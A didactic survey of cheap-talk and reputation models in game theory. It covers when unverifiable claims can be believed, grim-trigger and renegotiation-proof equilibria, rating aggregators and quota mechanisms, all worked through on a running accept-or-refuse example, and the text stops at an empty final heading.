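# Reputation and truthful signalling when the receiver cannot verify claims

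## When a costless claim can be believed in a single exchange

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies situations where one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the two may want different things. For example, a broker tells a client that a share is cheap, or a language model attaches a confidence of 90 per cent to its answer. The client and the user must decide before they can find out whether the claim was true, and sometimes they never find out. Reputation is the usual explanation of why anyone believes such claims, because a speaker who will need to be believed again has a reason not to lie now. The effect of reputation depends on what would happen without it, so this section starts with a single exchange between strangers who will not meet again.

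*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model in general form. There are two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender learns the state, a fact that the receiver does not know, and sends her a message. She then takes an action, and the game ends. Both players know beforehand how likely each state is. The predicted outcome is an equilibrium, in which the sender's message is the best he can send given how she will respond, her action is the best she can take given her beliefs after reading the message, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the prior probabilities and the way he actually reports. The last condition means that a rational receiver considers in which states he would have sent the message, rather than simply taking it at face value.

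Cheap talk is the special case in which the message itself has no effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that people respond to talk, and that a misinformed listener does something that is bad for herself and possibly for the speaker too.

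### The accept-or-refuse game

Suppose the sender knows whether his proposal is good or bad, but the receiver knows only that it is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The receiver gains 1 if she accepts a good proposal, loses 1 if she accepts a bad one and gets 0 if she refuses. The sender gains 1 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses. Given these odds, she expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from accepting, so she refuses. For her to accept, he would have to raise her estimate of the probability that the proposal is good to at least one half.

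His word alone cannot persuade her to accept. If she accepted whenever he said "good", he would say it about every proposal, since he gains just as much when she accepts a bad one. Her belief that the proposal is good would then stay at 0.4, and she would refuse. Letting her accept at random does not help either. Every message he uses must give him the same chance of acceptance, or he would drop the worse ones. If that chance were above zero, her belief after each message would have to be at least one half. But a rational receiver's beliefs, averaged over the messages she might hear, must equal her initial belief of 0.4. So every equilibrium of the single exchange ends in refusal, and both players get 0.

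Little (2023) proves a general version in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. If the sender cares only about getting the receiver to take a higher action, no equilibrium contains a message that raises her action above what she would have chosen without any message. In Sobel's version, talk can affect the receiver's action only if different types of sender, meaning senders who know different things, want different actions from her. Here both types want her to accept.

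In a babbling equilibrium, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when the players want exactly the same thing, because a sender who will be ignored has no reason to be informative, and the receiver is right to ignore uninformative messages. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the players share both a language and an interest. In their example, a firm, Rayco, must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job, and Sally prefers whichever job suits her ability. She tells the firm the truth, and the firm has every reason to believe her. They then change one cell of the payoff table so that a low-ability Sally also wants the demanding job, and the firm can no longer learn anything from what she says. Like this altered version, the accept-or-refuse game has no equilibrium better than babbling, so clearer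 wording would not help.

This failure leaves both of them worse off. If the sender had to report truthfully and the receiver acted on his reports, she would accept the 40 per cent of proposals that are good and refuse the rest, giving each of them an expected payoff of 0.4. He would agree to this before learning whether his proposal is good, but he has no reason to keep to it once he holds a bad one.

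### Commitment, costs and evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses the case in which the sender commits in advance, where the receiver can see it, to a rule for turning states into messages. This case is now called Bayesian persuasion. In the paper's leading example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report whatever it finds. The judge starts from a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Under the best design for the prosecutor, she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, while knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent.

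The same calculation works for the proposal. The sender commits to saying "good" about every good proposal and two thirds of the bad ones. The receiver then hears "good" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. Half of those reports are true, so she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and by the usual convention she accepts. His payoff is 0.8, and hers is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, no more than if he had never spoken. The result depends little on the convention about ties. If he lies about only 60 per cent of bad proposals, she strictly prefers to accept, and the payoffs are 0.76 for him and 0.04 for her.

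| What happens | Chance of acceptance | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, one exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful reports, which she acts on | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best rule under commitment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| She accepts everything | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

The payoffs add up to 0.8 in every row except the first. Accepting a bad proposal moves 1 from the receiver to the sender and creates nothing, so all the joint gain comes from accepting good proposals. Everything else only affects how the players divide that gain.

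Announcing the two-thirds rule would not be enough, because a sender who has just learned that his proposal is bad would rather say "good" for certain than with probability two thirds, and the receiver knows this. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where something holds the sender to his rule, including a prosecutor's legal duty to disclose, the advance registration of clinical trials, and procedures that an organisation follows because of a contract or its reputation. Little considers full commitment a strong assumption for most talk between individuals. It is still a useful benchmark, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain. In this game, the most he could earn from any kind of talk is 0.8.

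Costly signals are another way to restore honesty. Suppose the claim "good" costs the sender something, and costs more when the proposal is bad. On Little's condition, honest reporting is then an equilibrium if the cost is at most 1 with a good proposal and at least 1 with a bad one. At costs of 0.3 and 1.2, a sender with a good proposal nets 0.7 by making the claim, and a sender with a bad one would lose 0.2. Michael Spence's model of education as a signal of ability has this structure, and biologists have applied similar reasoning to the antlers of deer. However, the cost reduces the honest sender's expected payoff to 0.28, compared with the 0.4 he would have received from truthful cheap talk if the receiver had believed it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the related case in which lying itself is costly.

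A sender can withhold hard evidence but cannot fake it, so one with a good proposal shows the proof, and the receiver treats silence as bad news. The argument also holds when quality varies by degree. Little supposes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that only senders above one half reveal theirs. The silent senders then have an average quality of one quarter, so any of them above that average would do better to reveal theirs too. The same step applies to whatever silent group remains, until nearly everyone has disclosed. The argument requires a receiver who can recognise proof, which the receiver of cheap talk cannot do.

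### Truthful, informative and believed

A report is truthful if it states what the sender believes the state to be. These benchmarks also show that a truthful report may not persuade the receiver. In the single exchange, she turns down a sender who has a good proposal and truthfully says "good".

An informative report changes what a rational receiver believes, whatever its literal content. Sally could say "my ability is low" when it is high and the reverse when it is low; as Farrell and Rabin observe, a firm that knew this code would still put her in the right job. Each of her reports would be false, and all of the information would get through. A report can also be informative and make no difference. Suppose the sender says "good" about all good proposals and about 80 per cent of bad ones. Hearing "good" lifts the receiver's belief from 0.40 to about 0.45, and she still refuses. (This is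 an equilibrium too, since he gets 0 whatever he says. The single exchange rules out acceptance, which is a slightly weaker claim than ruling out information.)

A receiver believes a report when she acts as she would if it were literally true. Under the two-thirds rule, she acts on every "good" she hears even though half of them are lies, so a high rate of acceptance is not a sign of honesty.

### Partly shared interests

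The proposal game is one extreme. The other is the lantern signal from Paul Revere's ride, which the philosopher David Lewis used to explain how signals acquire meaning. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, add payoffs to the story. The sexton and the rider each get 8 if the rider's action fits what the redcoats are doing and 0 otherwise, so once a code is in place, neither has any reason to depart from it. Most advice falls between these extremes, and the classic treatment of such cases is by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

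In their model the state is a number. Both players want a higher action when the state is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. They show that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state.

In the leading example in Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007), a sender observes a state t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and reports it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver loses the square of the distance between her action and t, and the sender loses the square of the distance between her action and t + b, where b is his bias. If b = 0.1, the receiver cannot rely on exact reports. If she believed them, a sender who saw 0.3 would claim 0.4, and if she corrected for this by subtracting 0.1, he would add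 another 0.1.

The receiver can still believe two coarse messages, "low" and "high". The sender says "low" below some state x and "high" above it, and at x he is indifferent between them. A receiver who hears "low" picks the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and one who hears "high" picks (1 + x)/2. The sender at x would like the action x + 0.1, and he is indifferent when that is halfway between the two actions, so x + 0.1 = x/2 + 1/4. This gives x = 0.3 and actions of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees 0.2 would like an action of 0.3, so he would exaggerate slightly if he could. With only two messages, though, he can exaggerate only by saying "high", which leads to 0.65. He prefers 0.15, so he truthfully says "low".

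Three messages are too many at this bias. The indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three intervals would have a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and could not fit between 0 and 1. At a bias of 0.05, three intervals fit. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two do not fit, and only babbling remains.

Coarse messages help both players. At b = 0.1, moving from babbling to two messages cuts the receiver's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, before the sender learns the state both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in it as the two players' preferences move closer together. Real players might not reach that equilibrium, since babbling also remains possible. Sobel reports an argument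 in its favour from work with Ying Chen and Navin Kartik. An equilibrium fails their test if the sender in the lowest state would rather have the receiver know the truth. At b = 0.1, that sender wants the action 0.1. Under babbling he gets 0.5, so he would much prefer that the receiver knew the truth and chose 0. With two messages he gets 0.15, which is closer to what he wants than 0 is, so only the informative equilibrium passes.

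Even a sender who wants every proposal accepted may share an interest with the receiver once he has more than one to offer. Little points out that a claim about which of several requests matters more can be credible even when a claim about each one alone would not be. Suppose the sender has two independent proposals of the earlier kind and names the better one. At least one is good with probability 0.64, so the receiver accepts the one he names and refuses the other. He earns 1 whichever he names, so he has no reason to mislead her, and her expected payoff is 0.28. This could break down if he earned slightly more from one of the two, because he would be tempted to name that one every time.

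### Three senses of "cannot verify"

What the receiver discovers after she acts makes no difference in a single exchange, but it matters a great deal if the players meet again. The phrase "cannot verify" then covers very different situations, depending on what she later discovers.

Sometimes the receiver cannot check the claim before she acts but learns the state in full afterwards. If she accepts a proposal the sender called good and it yields −1, she knows he lied and can hold it against him the next time they meet.

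More often, the receiver later gets only partial or noisy evidence about the claim. When a share that a broker recommended falls, the client cannot tell whether the broker was dishonest or unlucky, and if she drops every broker whose tip fails, she will drop honest ones too. A receiver's own choices can also limit her evidence. If she refuses a proposal, she may never learn whether it was good, so her record of the sender covers only the times she trusted him.

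With some claims, such as a report about the sender's own motives, the receiver never learns whether they were true. She can judge him only by the history of what he said. She may notice that he has called nine proposals in ten good when the odds are four in ten, but she cannot identify any single report as a lie. Which of these conditions holds determines whether repeated dealings can keep the sender truthful, and how close they can bring the two players to the 0.4 each that truth would yield.

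## Claims that can be checked afterwards and the threat of disbelief

Suppose the same sender and receiver play the accept-or-refuse game repeatedly, with a new proposal each round. Each proposal is good with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The receiver still cannot check a report before she acts, but she may discover afterwards whether it was true. She accepts proposals the sender calls good and refuses those he calls bad until she discovers that he has lied, after which she refuses every proposal.

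Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare it to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The receiver would be willing to carry out the threat because permanent disbelief means playing the babbling equilibrium of the single exchange in every round.

### How patient the sender must be

A sender with a good proposal has no reason to lie. With a bad one, he gains 1 now by calling it good. What he puts at risk is the receiver's trust, which earns him 0.4 a round on average. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. All the later rounds together are therefore worth 0.4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.4δ/(1 − δ) to him today. Let d be the chance that a lie comes to light, and assume for now that she never mistakes a true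 report for a lie. Telling the truth is at least as good as lying if

1 ≤ d × 0.4δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.4d).

It is enough to consider one lie at a time, because if no single lie pays, no series of lies does either.

δ must be at least 0.714 if every lie comes to light, and at least 0.909 if only one in four does. If δ is read as the probability, after each round, that the two will meet again, the sender stays truthful only if he expects at least 2.5/d further rounds.

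| Chance that a lie comes to light (d) | Smallest δ that keeps him truthful | Further rounds he must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.962 | 25 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

At d = 0 the condition becomes δ ≥ 1, so the argument fails for every δ below 1. A sender whose lies are never discovered loses nothing by lying, however patient he is. His reports can stay informative only through a mechanism that doesn't depend on exposing lies. A quota on how often he can say "good" might be one.

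Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, make the same calculation for a construction firm that wants a series of mayors to approve its projects. One project in three is good and every lie is discovered, so δ has to exceed 0.75 for the firm to stay honest. If only one project in ten were good, the threshold would rise to 0.909. A sender earns less from a reputation for honesty when good proposals are rarer, so the threat of disbelief is weakest when receivers have most reason to be wary.

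A limited period of disbelief can be enough to deter lying. With δ = 0.9 and every lie exposed, three rounds of disbelief would reduce the sender's payoff by about 0.98, slightly less than he gains from a lie. Four rounds would reduce it by 1.24, which is enough to deter him.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The calculation is a special case of a general result about repeated games, the folk theorem. Suppose the truth comes out after every round. Take any pair of average payoffs that the two players could produce together and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields that pair. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including those that follow a lie, so neither relies on an empty threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics credit Meng (2021) with a folk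 theorem for essentially this kind of repeated cheap talk.

In the running example, each player can hold the other's payoff down to 0. The feasible payoff pairs that give each player at least 0 form a triangle. At one corner, both players get 0. At the second, which is truth-telling, both get 0.4. At the third, which is the sender's best outcome under commitment, the sender gets 0.8 and the receiver gets 0. A patient pair could settle on truth, on a mixture of truth and lies that leaves the receiver with almost nothing, or on hardly communicating at all.

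The theorem therefore shows that truth-telling is possible but not that it is likely, because babbling after every history also remains an equilibrium. More patience makes more outcomes possible but does not determine which one occurs.

### Why permanent disbelief may not last

Permanent disbelief lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.4 a round, as much as the sender's, although she did nothing wrong. After a lie, both would do better to agree that he will be truthful again and she will listen again. Kivinen and Kuzmics give the example of a parent who has threatened to stop believing a child and does not really want to do it. But if the sender expects forgiveness, the threat does little to deter him from lying.

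They therefore use a test from Farrell and Maskin to ask which equilibria survive when the players can renegotiate. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes after one history is worse for both players than a continuation it prescribes after another. The grim trigger fails this test. So does the four-round version, since both players would rather skip the four rounds.

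Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that in every equilibrium that passes the test, the receiver's payoff falls short of her best one by at least a fixed amount, at any level of patience. This is because she must earn at least as much while punishing the sender as she earned before, or she would agree to call the punishment off. If she was already earning nearly the maximum, the punishment must be nearly the same as ordinary play, with him reporting truthfully and her believing him. That would not punish him, because a sender whom she believes can gain by lying.

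The proof requires some conflict of interest and a different best action for the receiver in each state. It can fail if she has extra actions that hurt the sender without lowering her own payoff, and Kivinen and Kuzmics construct an example with two such actions. A receiver who can only believe or ignore a claim has none.

In their examples, the outcomes that pass the test are compromises. One example is a sales game with the same incentives as the accept-or-refuse game. Converted to the payoffs used here, their formula gives the receiver less than 0.229 a round in any efficient outcome that passes the test, compared with 0.4 when the sender reports truthfully and she acts on the reports. The sender gets the rest of the joint 0.8, which is more than 0.571.

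For example, one outcome gives the receiver 0.2 a round and the sender 0.6. He reports truthfully, and she accepts every proposal he calls good and, as a favour, one third of those he calls bad. If he lies, she punishes him for a while by accepting only 55 per cent of the proposals he calls good and none of the others. He has to report truthfully until the punishment ends. She earns 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 a round during this time, slightly more than before, so she has no reason to end it early. Even if he lied in every round of the punishment, he would get at most 0.55, less than the 0.6 he had. To earn more than 0.229 in ordinary play, she would have to accept so many proposals during the punishment that a lying sender would be no worse off than before. She might also be tempted to stop doing him favours. If she does, he calls more bad proposals good for a time.

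The same payoffs can arise without favours if he calls one third of the bad proposals good and she accepts everything he calls good, even though she knows he does this. In both cases, he benefits from information that she lacks.

When interests overlap more, the compromise can be very good for both. In the example from the last section, where the sender wants an action 0.1 higher than the receiver does, he can report the state exactly while she chooses an action a little less than 0.05 above the state. Each then loses about 0.0025 a round, whereas in the two-message equilibrium of the single exchange she loses 0.031 and he loses 0.041. In this example the receiver does at least as well as the sender in every efficient outcome that passes the test, while in the sales game the sender gets the larger share.

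The main model assumes that after every round each player sees the other's entire strategy, including what the sender would have said about a proposal he did not have and how likely he was to say it. Kivinen and Kuzmics call this assumption extremely strong. They argue that the negative result does not need it, and that the compromises in their two examples still work if the players see only the state, the message and the action. For instance, the receiver could accept every third proposal that the sender calls bad instead of deciding by chance. They leave the general case as a conjecture, and even this weaker version assumes that the players learn the true state after every round.

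The test also allows permanent babbling, because an equilibrium that prescribes babbling after every history contains nothing better to switch to. This is lenient, since two people who can agree to abandon a punishment could presumably agree to abandon permanent babbling too.

### What a public record should contain

An online seller rarely sells to the same customer twice, but he has a reason to be truthful because later customers can read what earlier ones reported. Each customer cares only about her own purchase, so she will not buy something she knows to be bad just to benefit him.

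Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, a later version of the paper about the mayors, study what such a record should contain. If the record is complete and always accurate, a patient sender can tell the truth in every round and never suffer the punishment. However, he cannot earn more than he would by telling the truth, even though commitment would double his payoff in the accept-or-refuse game.

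With commitment, the sender would lie about some bad proposals and not others. Without it, he does this only if he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about a bad proposal, because otherwise he would lie about all of them. A lie that receivers act on gains him 1 immediately, so later disbelief must lower his future payoff by exactly 1. His average payoff is therefore no higher than if he had happened to tell the truth every time, which is at most 0.4. If he follows the two-thirds rule between punishments, trust repeatedly breaks down, he still averages 0.4, and the receivers get nothing.

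Best and Quigley propose a remedy they call a coin and cup. In the running example, a die could replace the coin. Before each report, the sender looks at the die under a cup, and the receiver sees it only after she has acted. If the proposal is bad, he calls it good when the die shows one to four and tells the truth when it shows five or six. He lies about two thirds of bad proposals, but everyone can check afterwards that he followed his rule, so punishments never have to happen. He gets 0.8 and she gets 0, so the remedy restores his power to commit but does not make him honest.

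Receivers have more at stake when the record contains mistakes. Suppose each review matches the true quality with probability p. To deter a lie that gains the sender 1 and draws a bad review with probability p, a bad review has to lower the sender's payoff by 1/p. But an honest seller of a good product also gets a bad review with probability 1 − p, and he receives the same penalty. Best and Quigley's calculation, with the odds used here, gives each side an average payoff of 0.4 × (2p − 1)/p under truthful reporting. This is 0.36 when nine reviews in ten are right and 0.27 when three in four are. The loss comes from false alarms. In the trigger calculation, where the only mistakes were missed lies, a low d made truth harder to sustain, but a sender who was patient enough still earned the full 0.4 because honest reports never set off the punishment.

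Customers who are as long-lived and patient as the seller can avoid the waste by judging him on hundreds of reviews instead of one. This fails when the customers are a series of strangers who can read the whole record. Suppose the seller faces a test after every thousand reviews and is so far ahead that he will pass whatever he does now. He will then call everything good. A customer who sees the record can work this out, so she refuses to buy, and the test loses its purpose.

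Showing customers less information solves this problem. In Best and Quigley's model, a "review aggregator" rates the seller either good or bad. At the end of each long block of reviews, it counts the bad ones. If there are too many, it switches the rating to bad for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller. Customers see the rating, but not the reviews or the date of the next test. The seller still lies freely at certain moments, but no customer knows whether she has arrived at one of them, so she responds to his average honesty and buys. With long enough blocks, an honest seller almost never fails the test, and payoffs come arbitrarily close to those available under commitment. The published article, *Persuasion for the long run*, makes the stronger claim that coarse summaries let the sender reach any communication equilibrium he prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without any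 loss of payoff.

That range includes both near-complete honesty and the two-thirds rule, so what receivers gain depends on the standard the aggregator enforces. The aggregator also has to keep its secrets, because a customer who learned the date of the next test would face the same problem as with the full record.

In support of their model, Best and Quigley cite a 2002 rule by which an American association of securities dealers required brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 per cent, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. Both changes fit the model, although the brokerages were disclosing how often they said "buy", not how often they were right.

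### Scores that miss most lies

The customers in these models know how the record comes about and allow for it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) instead considers customers who take a score at face value. A seller of refurbished phones has a public score between 0 and 1, which buyers read as the probability that he admits a fault when a phone has one. The score rises when he admits a fault and falls when someone catches him hiding one. It doesn't change when the phone is good or when nobody notices his lie.

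This record includes every honest admission but only the lies that someone detects. If the seller lies about a share u of the bad phones, and each lie has a chance γ of detection, his score settles around (1 − u)/(1 − u + γu). With a 25 per cent chance of detection, a seller who lies about half the bad phones ends up with a score of 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, although he is honest about only half of them. At this detection rate, the gap between score and honesty is widest for a seller who lies about two thirds of the bad phones. His score settles at two thirds, although he is honest about only one third of them.

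The overstatement can cause buyers large losses. In the accept-or-refuse game, a receiver accepts as long as she thinks the sender lies about no more than two thirds of bad proposals. With these numbers, if she trusts the score, he can lie about 89 per cent of bad proposals and she will still be just willing to accept. He would get 0.93 a round, more than the 0.8 maximum he could get from any form of communication with a rational receiver, and she would lose 0.13.

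A buyer who knows γ can correct the distortion by working backwards from the score to the lying rate that would produce it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that, when the score adjusts slowly, a seller facing such buyers gains nothing from managing his reputation. He does best either by always being honest or by lying about every bad phone, depending on how much buyers mind a bad purchase compared with a missed good one. In their baseline case, he sells in 42 per cent of rounds when buyers trust the score and in 30 per cent when they correct it. They also find that building up a score to exploit it later does no better than holding it at one well-chosen level, unless switching between honesty and deception is costly or demand is seasonal.

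They assume the naive reading of the score and do not derive it from anything the buyers know. Correcting the score requires knowing how many lies go unnoticed, which the score cannot include. A platform could estimate this number by inspecting a random sample of products, and publish the result.

### Choosing when to check

In all these models the chance of exposure is fixed, but a receiver can often pay to raise it by checking the report. If she were certain that a check would confirm the report, she would not pay for one, and a sender who knew that she never checked would start to lie.

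In Lukyanov's (2025) *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, the receiver in each round either trusts the sender or pays for a check that reveals without error whether he told the truth. Everyone can see whether she checked, but his conduct stays hidden unless she did. Both sides therefore have a reputation, his for honesty and hers for vigilance. In equilibrium she checks when her confidence in him is low, and he deceives her when he doubts that she is vigilant. Checks become rarer as clean results accumulate. She checks over a wider range of beliefs when he has more to gain from lying, and over a narrower range when checking costs more. Lukyanov also predicts that broken relationships will cluster after bursts of checking, because that is when lies are discovered.

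In the basic version, a detected lie ends the relationship. Lukyanov argues that a finite period of compulsory checks, like a regulator putting a firm on probation, can support the same behaviour. This keeps trade going during the punishment, at least when the checks confirm the reports, so it wastes less than disbelief does.

In a simplified version of the model, checking is just frequent enough when its probability is (1 − δ)/δ, or 11 per cent at δ = 0.9, which leaves the sender indifferent about lying. Solving the trigger calculation for the chance of exposure, d, instead of the discount factor gives a threshold of the same form, (1 − δ)/(0.4δ), or 28 per cent at the same δ. The two thresholds differ because the sender stands to lose different amounts. Lukyanov's figure is based on valuing the continuing relationship at the full gain from a lie in every future round, which is the most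 it could be worth, while a truthful sender in the accept-or-refuse game earns only 0.4 of that. The 11 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum, and a sender who earns less from being honest needs more frequent checks.

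## Claims that are never checked

Suppose the receiver never learns whether any proposal was good. She can't catch the sender in a lie, so she never has reason to carry out a threat to stop believing him. But she can still compare how often he says "good" with the four-in-ten chance that a proposal is good.

The receiver can therefore limit how many reports she counts as "good". Suppose that in each block of 100 rounds, the sender may say "good" 40 times and "bad" 60 times, and she accepts the proposals he calls good. If he says "good" a forty-first time, she counts it as "bad" and refuses. Once he has said "bad" 60 times, she counts every remaining report in the block as "good" and accepts. Economists call such a rule a quota.

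### What a quota stops and what it misses

Exaggerating no longer helps the sender, because the receiver accepts exactly 40 proposals in each block whatever he says, and he can only choose which 40. If he calls a bad proposal good and a good one bad, the record still contains 40 "good" reports and 60 "bad" ones, so she cannot tell that he lied.

Whether he wants to make such a swap depends on how much acceptance is worth to him in each state. Suppose it is worth 1 when the proposal is good and 0.8 when it is bad, perhaps because bad proposals bring him complaints later. In a single exchange, he would still call every proposal good. Under the quota, each swap gains him 0.8 and loses him 1, a net loss of 0.2, so telling the truth is strictly best. In a block with exactly 40 good proposals, he gets 40 by telling the truth, 35.2 on average by saying "good" at random, and 32 by saying it only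 about bad proposals.

If acceptance always gives the sender a payoff of 1, as in the original game, every way of using the quota gives him a total of 40 without discounting, so he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If he is impatient, he prefers to use the quota early. At δ = 0.99, 40 acceptances at the start of the block are worth 33.1 to him today, while the same number spread over the block by truthful reports are worth about 25.4. He would therefore say "good" in the first 40 rounds whatever he saw, and a receiver who foresaw this would refuse.

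Impatience also matters in the 0.8 case. At δ = 0.99, he would rather have a bad proposal accepted today than wait more than 22 rounds for a good one. Unless δ is at least 0.998, he can gain from some swap within a block of 100 rounds.

The receiver also loses some payoff to chance. The number of good proposals in 100 rounds differs from 40 by about four on average, so even a sender who wants to be truthful has to misreport a few. If he could see all 100 proposals in advance and lied only as often as the quota required, the receiver would earn about 0.36 a round instead of 0.4. In blocks of 10,000 rounds she would earn 0.396, but δ would have to be about 0.99998 to rule out every swap.

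### Linking many decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein turned this idea into a general theorem about group decisions. They credit an early version to Robert Townsend, who showed in 1982 that two people can share risk almost efficiently if the one with the uncertain income may claim a bad year only a limited number of times.

In their voting example, two people choose between options a and b. Each prefers one option either mildly, with strength 1, or strongly, with strength 2, and all four preferences are equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should get his way. A vote on a single decision can't achieve this, because both would claim to care strongly. But over many such decisions, a rule can require each person to claim each of the four preferences exactly a quarter of the time. Someone who reports a mild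 preference as strong then has to report a strong one as mild on another decision, so he ends up winning more often where he cares less.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with enough linked decisions this method comes arbitrarily close to any outcome that is efficient before people learn their preferences. Each person can secure almost his full share by being as truthful as his budget permits, whatever the others do. The fraction of decisions on which he must lie to stay within the budget shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original definition of "approximately truthful" set too tight a bound on lies. Under their looser bound, the fraction of lies still goes to zero as K grows.

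The swaps are unprofitable because the rule is efficient. Suppose a person could gain by exchanging his reports on two decisions. The designer could then build the same exchange into the rule, making him better off and leaving everyone else as they were, so the original rule could not have been efficient. This argument assumes that the others care about the decision and their own preferences but not about what he knows. The receiver in the accept-or-refuse game does care about what the sender knows, so a swap that helps him can hurt her even when the rule is efficient. She therefore has to look at the sender's payoffs to see whether a quota will work.

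The theorem also assumes that someone can fix the rule in advance. A receiver who only listens to advice cannot do this, and she will sometimes want to break her own quota. If the sender has used all his "bad" reports with ten rounds to go, keeping to the quota means accepting the last ten proposals blindly, at an expected loss of 0.2 each.

### A receiver who cannot bind herself

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2013), in *Dynamic sender–receiver games*, show how a quota can survive without an authority to enforce it. The receiver in their model learns neither the states nor her own payoffs, but the sender sees what she does. If she departs from the quota, he never gives her information again. If both are patient enough, she keeps to the quota because his future reports are worth more to her than avoiding a loss in the few rounds when it hurts her.

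Their leading example has two equally likely states, L and R, and two actions, l and r. The receiver wants the action to match the state. The sender always prefers r, which is worth 2 to him, while l is worth, say, 1.5 in state L and 1 in state R. Without information, the receiver always chooses r, so the sender gets 2 by babbling. Under a quota that requires equal numbers of "L" and "R", he reports truthfully and averages 1.75. He would prefer to be ignored, but saying "R" every time would not achieve this, because the receiver would then play l for the second half of the block and he would average 1.625. The receiver gets 1.5 from his truthful reports, compared with 1 from babbling.

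The simplest version uses blocks of two rounds. In the first round, the sender reports the state and the receiver acts on his report. In the second, she ignores him and takes the action she did not take in the first. With these payoffs, telling the truth is his best choice if δ is above two thirds. The receiver loses by acting blindly half the time, and longer blocks reduce that loss.

### Lies that no test can detect

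Renault and colleagues show that when the states are independent from round to round, testing the reports for streaks or other patterns does not help the receiver catch swaps.

Their argument also applies to the proposals. Suppose that a sender with a good proposal always behaves as he would with a bad one, and that with a bad one he behaves as he would with a good one two times in three, at random. He then acts as if he had a good proposal in 0.6 × 2/3 = 40 per cent of rounds, which is as often as he really has one. His messages show the same frequencies and streaks as before. The sender can always permute the states in this way, exchanging one for another without changing the overall statistics.

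An equilibrium must therefore give him no reason to use them. Let a be the average rate at which she accepts good proposals and b the rate for bad ones, and let h be what the acceptance of a bad proposal is worth to him, when a good one is worth 1. The disguise changes his average payoff by

0.4 × (a − b) × (h − 1).

If h is below 1, the disguise leaves him worse off whenever she accepts good proposals more often than bad ones (a > b), and a patient pair can come close to full truth. If h is above 1, as it might be for a trader eager to get rid of faulty stock, the disguise benefits him whenever a > b, so a cannot exceed b in equilibrium. Her payoff, 0.4a − 0.6b, is then negative unless she refuses everything. She therefore refuses every proposal even when h is only 1.001, however patient both players are.

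This sharp split is typical. Renault and colleagues prove that, in the class of games their full characterisation covers, either every equilibrium gives the players babbling payoffs, and still does after any small change in the game, or some arbitrarily small change makes their quota method work. With two states, the payoffs that very patient players can reach are the same whether good proposals arrive independently or in long runs, provided every run eventually ends.

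Richer tests can help when the states follow a more distinctive order. In one of their examples, five states sit in a circle and the state moves one step left or right each round. Both players get 1 when the receiver's action matches the state, but the sender gets a bit more, say 1.2, when she confuses states 0 and 1. If she checked only frequencies, he would always exchange those two labels. But she can also check that each report is next to the previous one on the circle. If he reports 1 when the state is 0, then half the time the state moves to 4, which is not next to 1. He must then either lie again, which earns him nothing that round, or report 4 truthfully, which exposes him. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the players are patient and his gain from the confusion is small enough.

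Statistical checks cannot help with a claim about something that never changes. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, consider a sender who always wants the same action and whose state is fixed. In the running example, suppose the sender is permanently good or bad, with the usual odds, and the receiver decides each round whether to accept him. He will make whichever claim leads to more acceptances, so both claims must lead to the same discounted total. Each unit of acceptance then brings her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so she always refuses. Margaria and Smolin show that this would hold even if she could commit to a rule. A report about a sender's lasting motives is a claim of this kind, but a report about a new proposal each week is not.

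### Three answers for a sender who only wants acceptance

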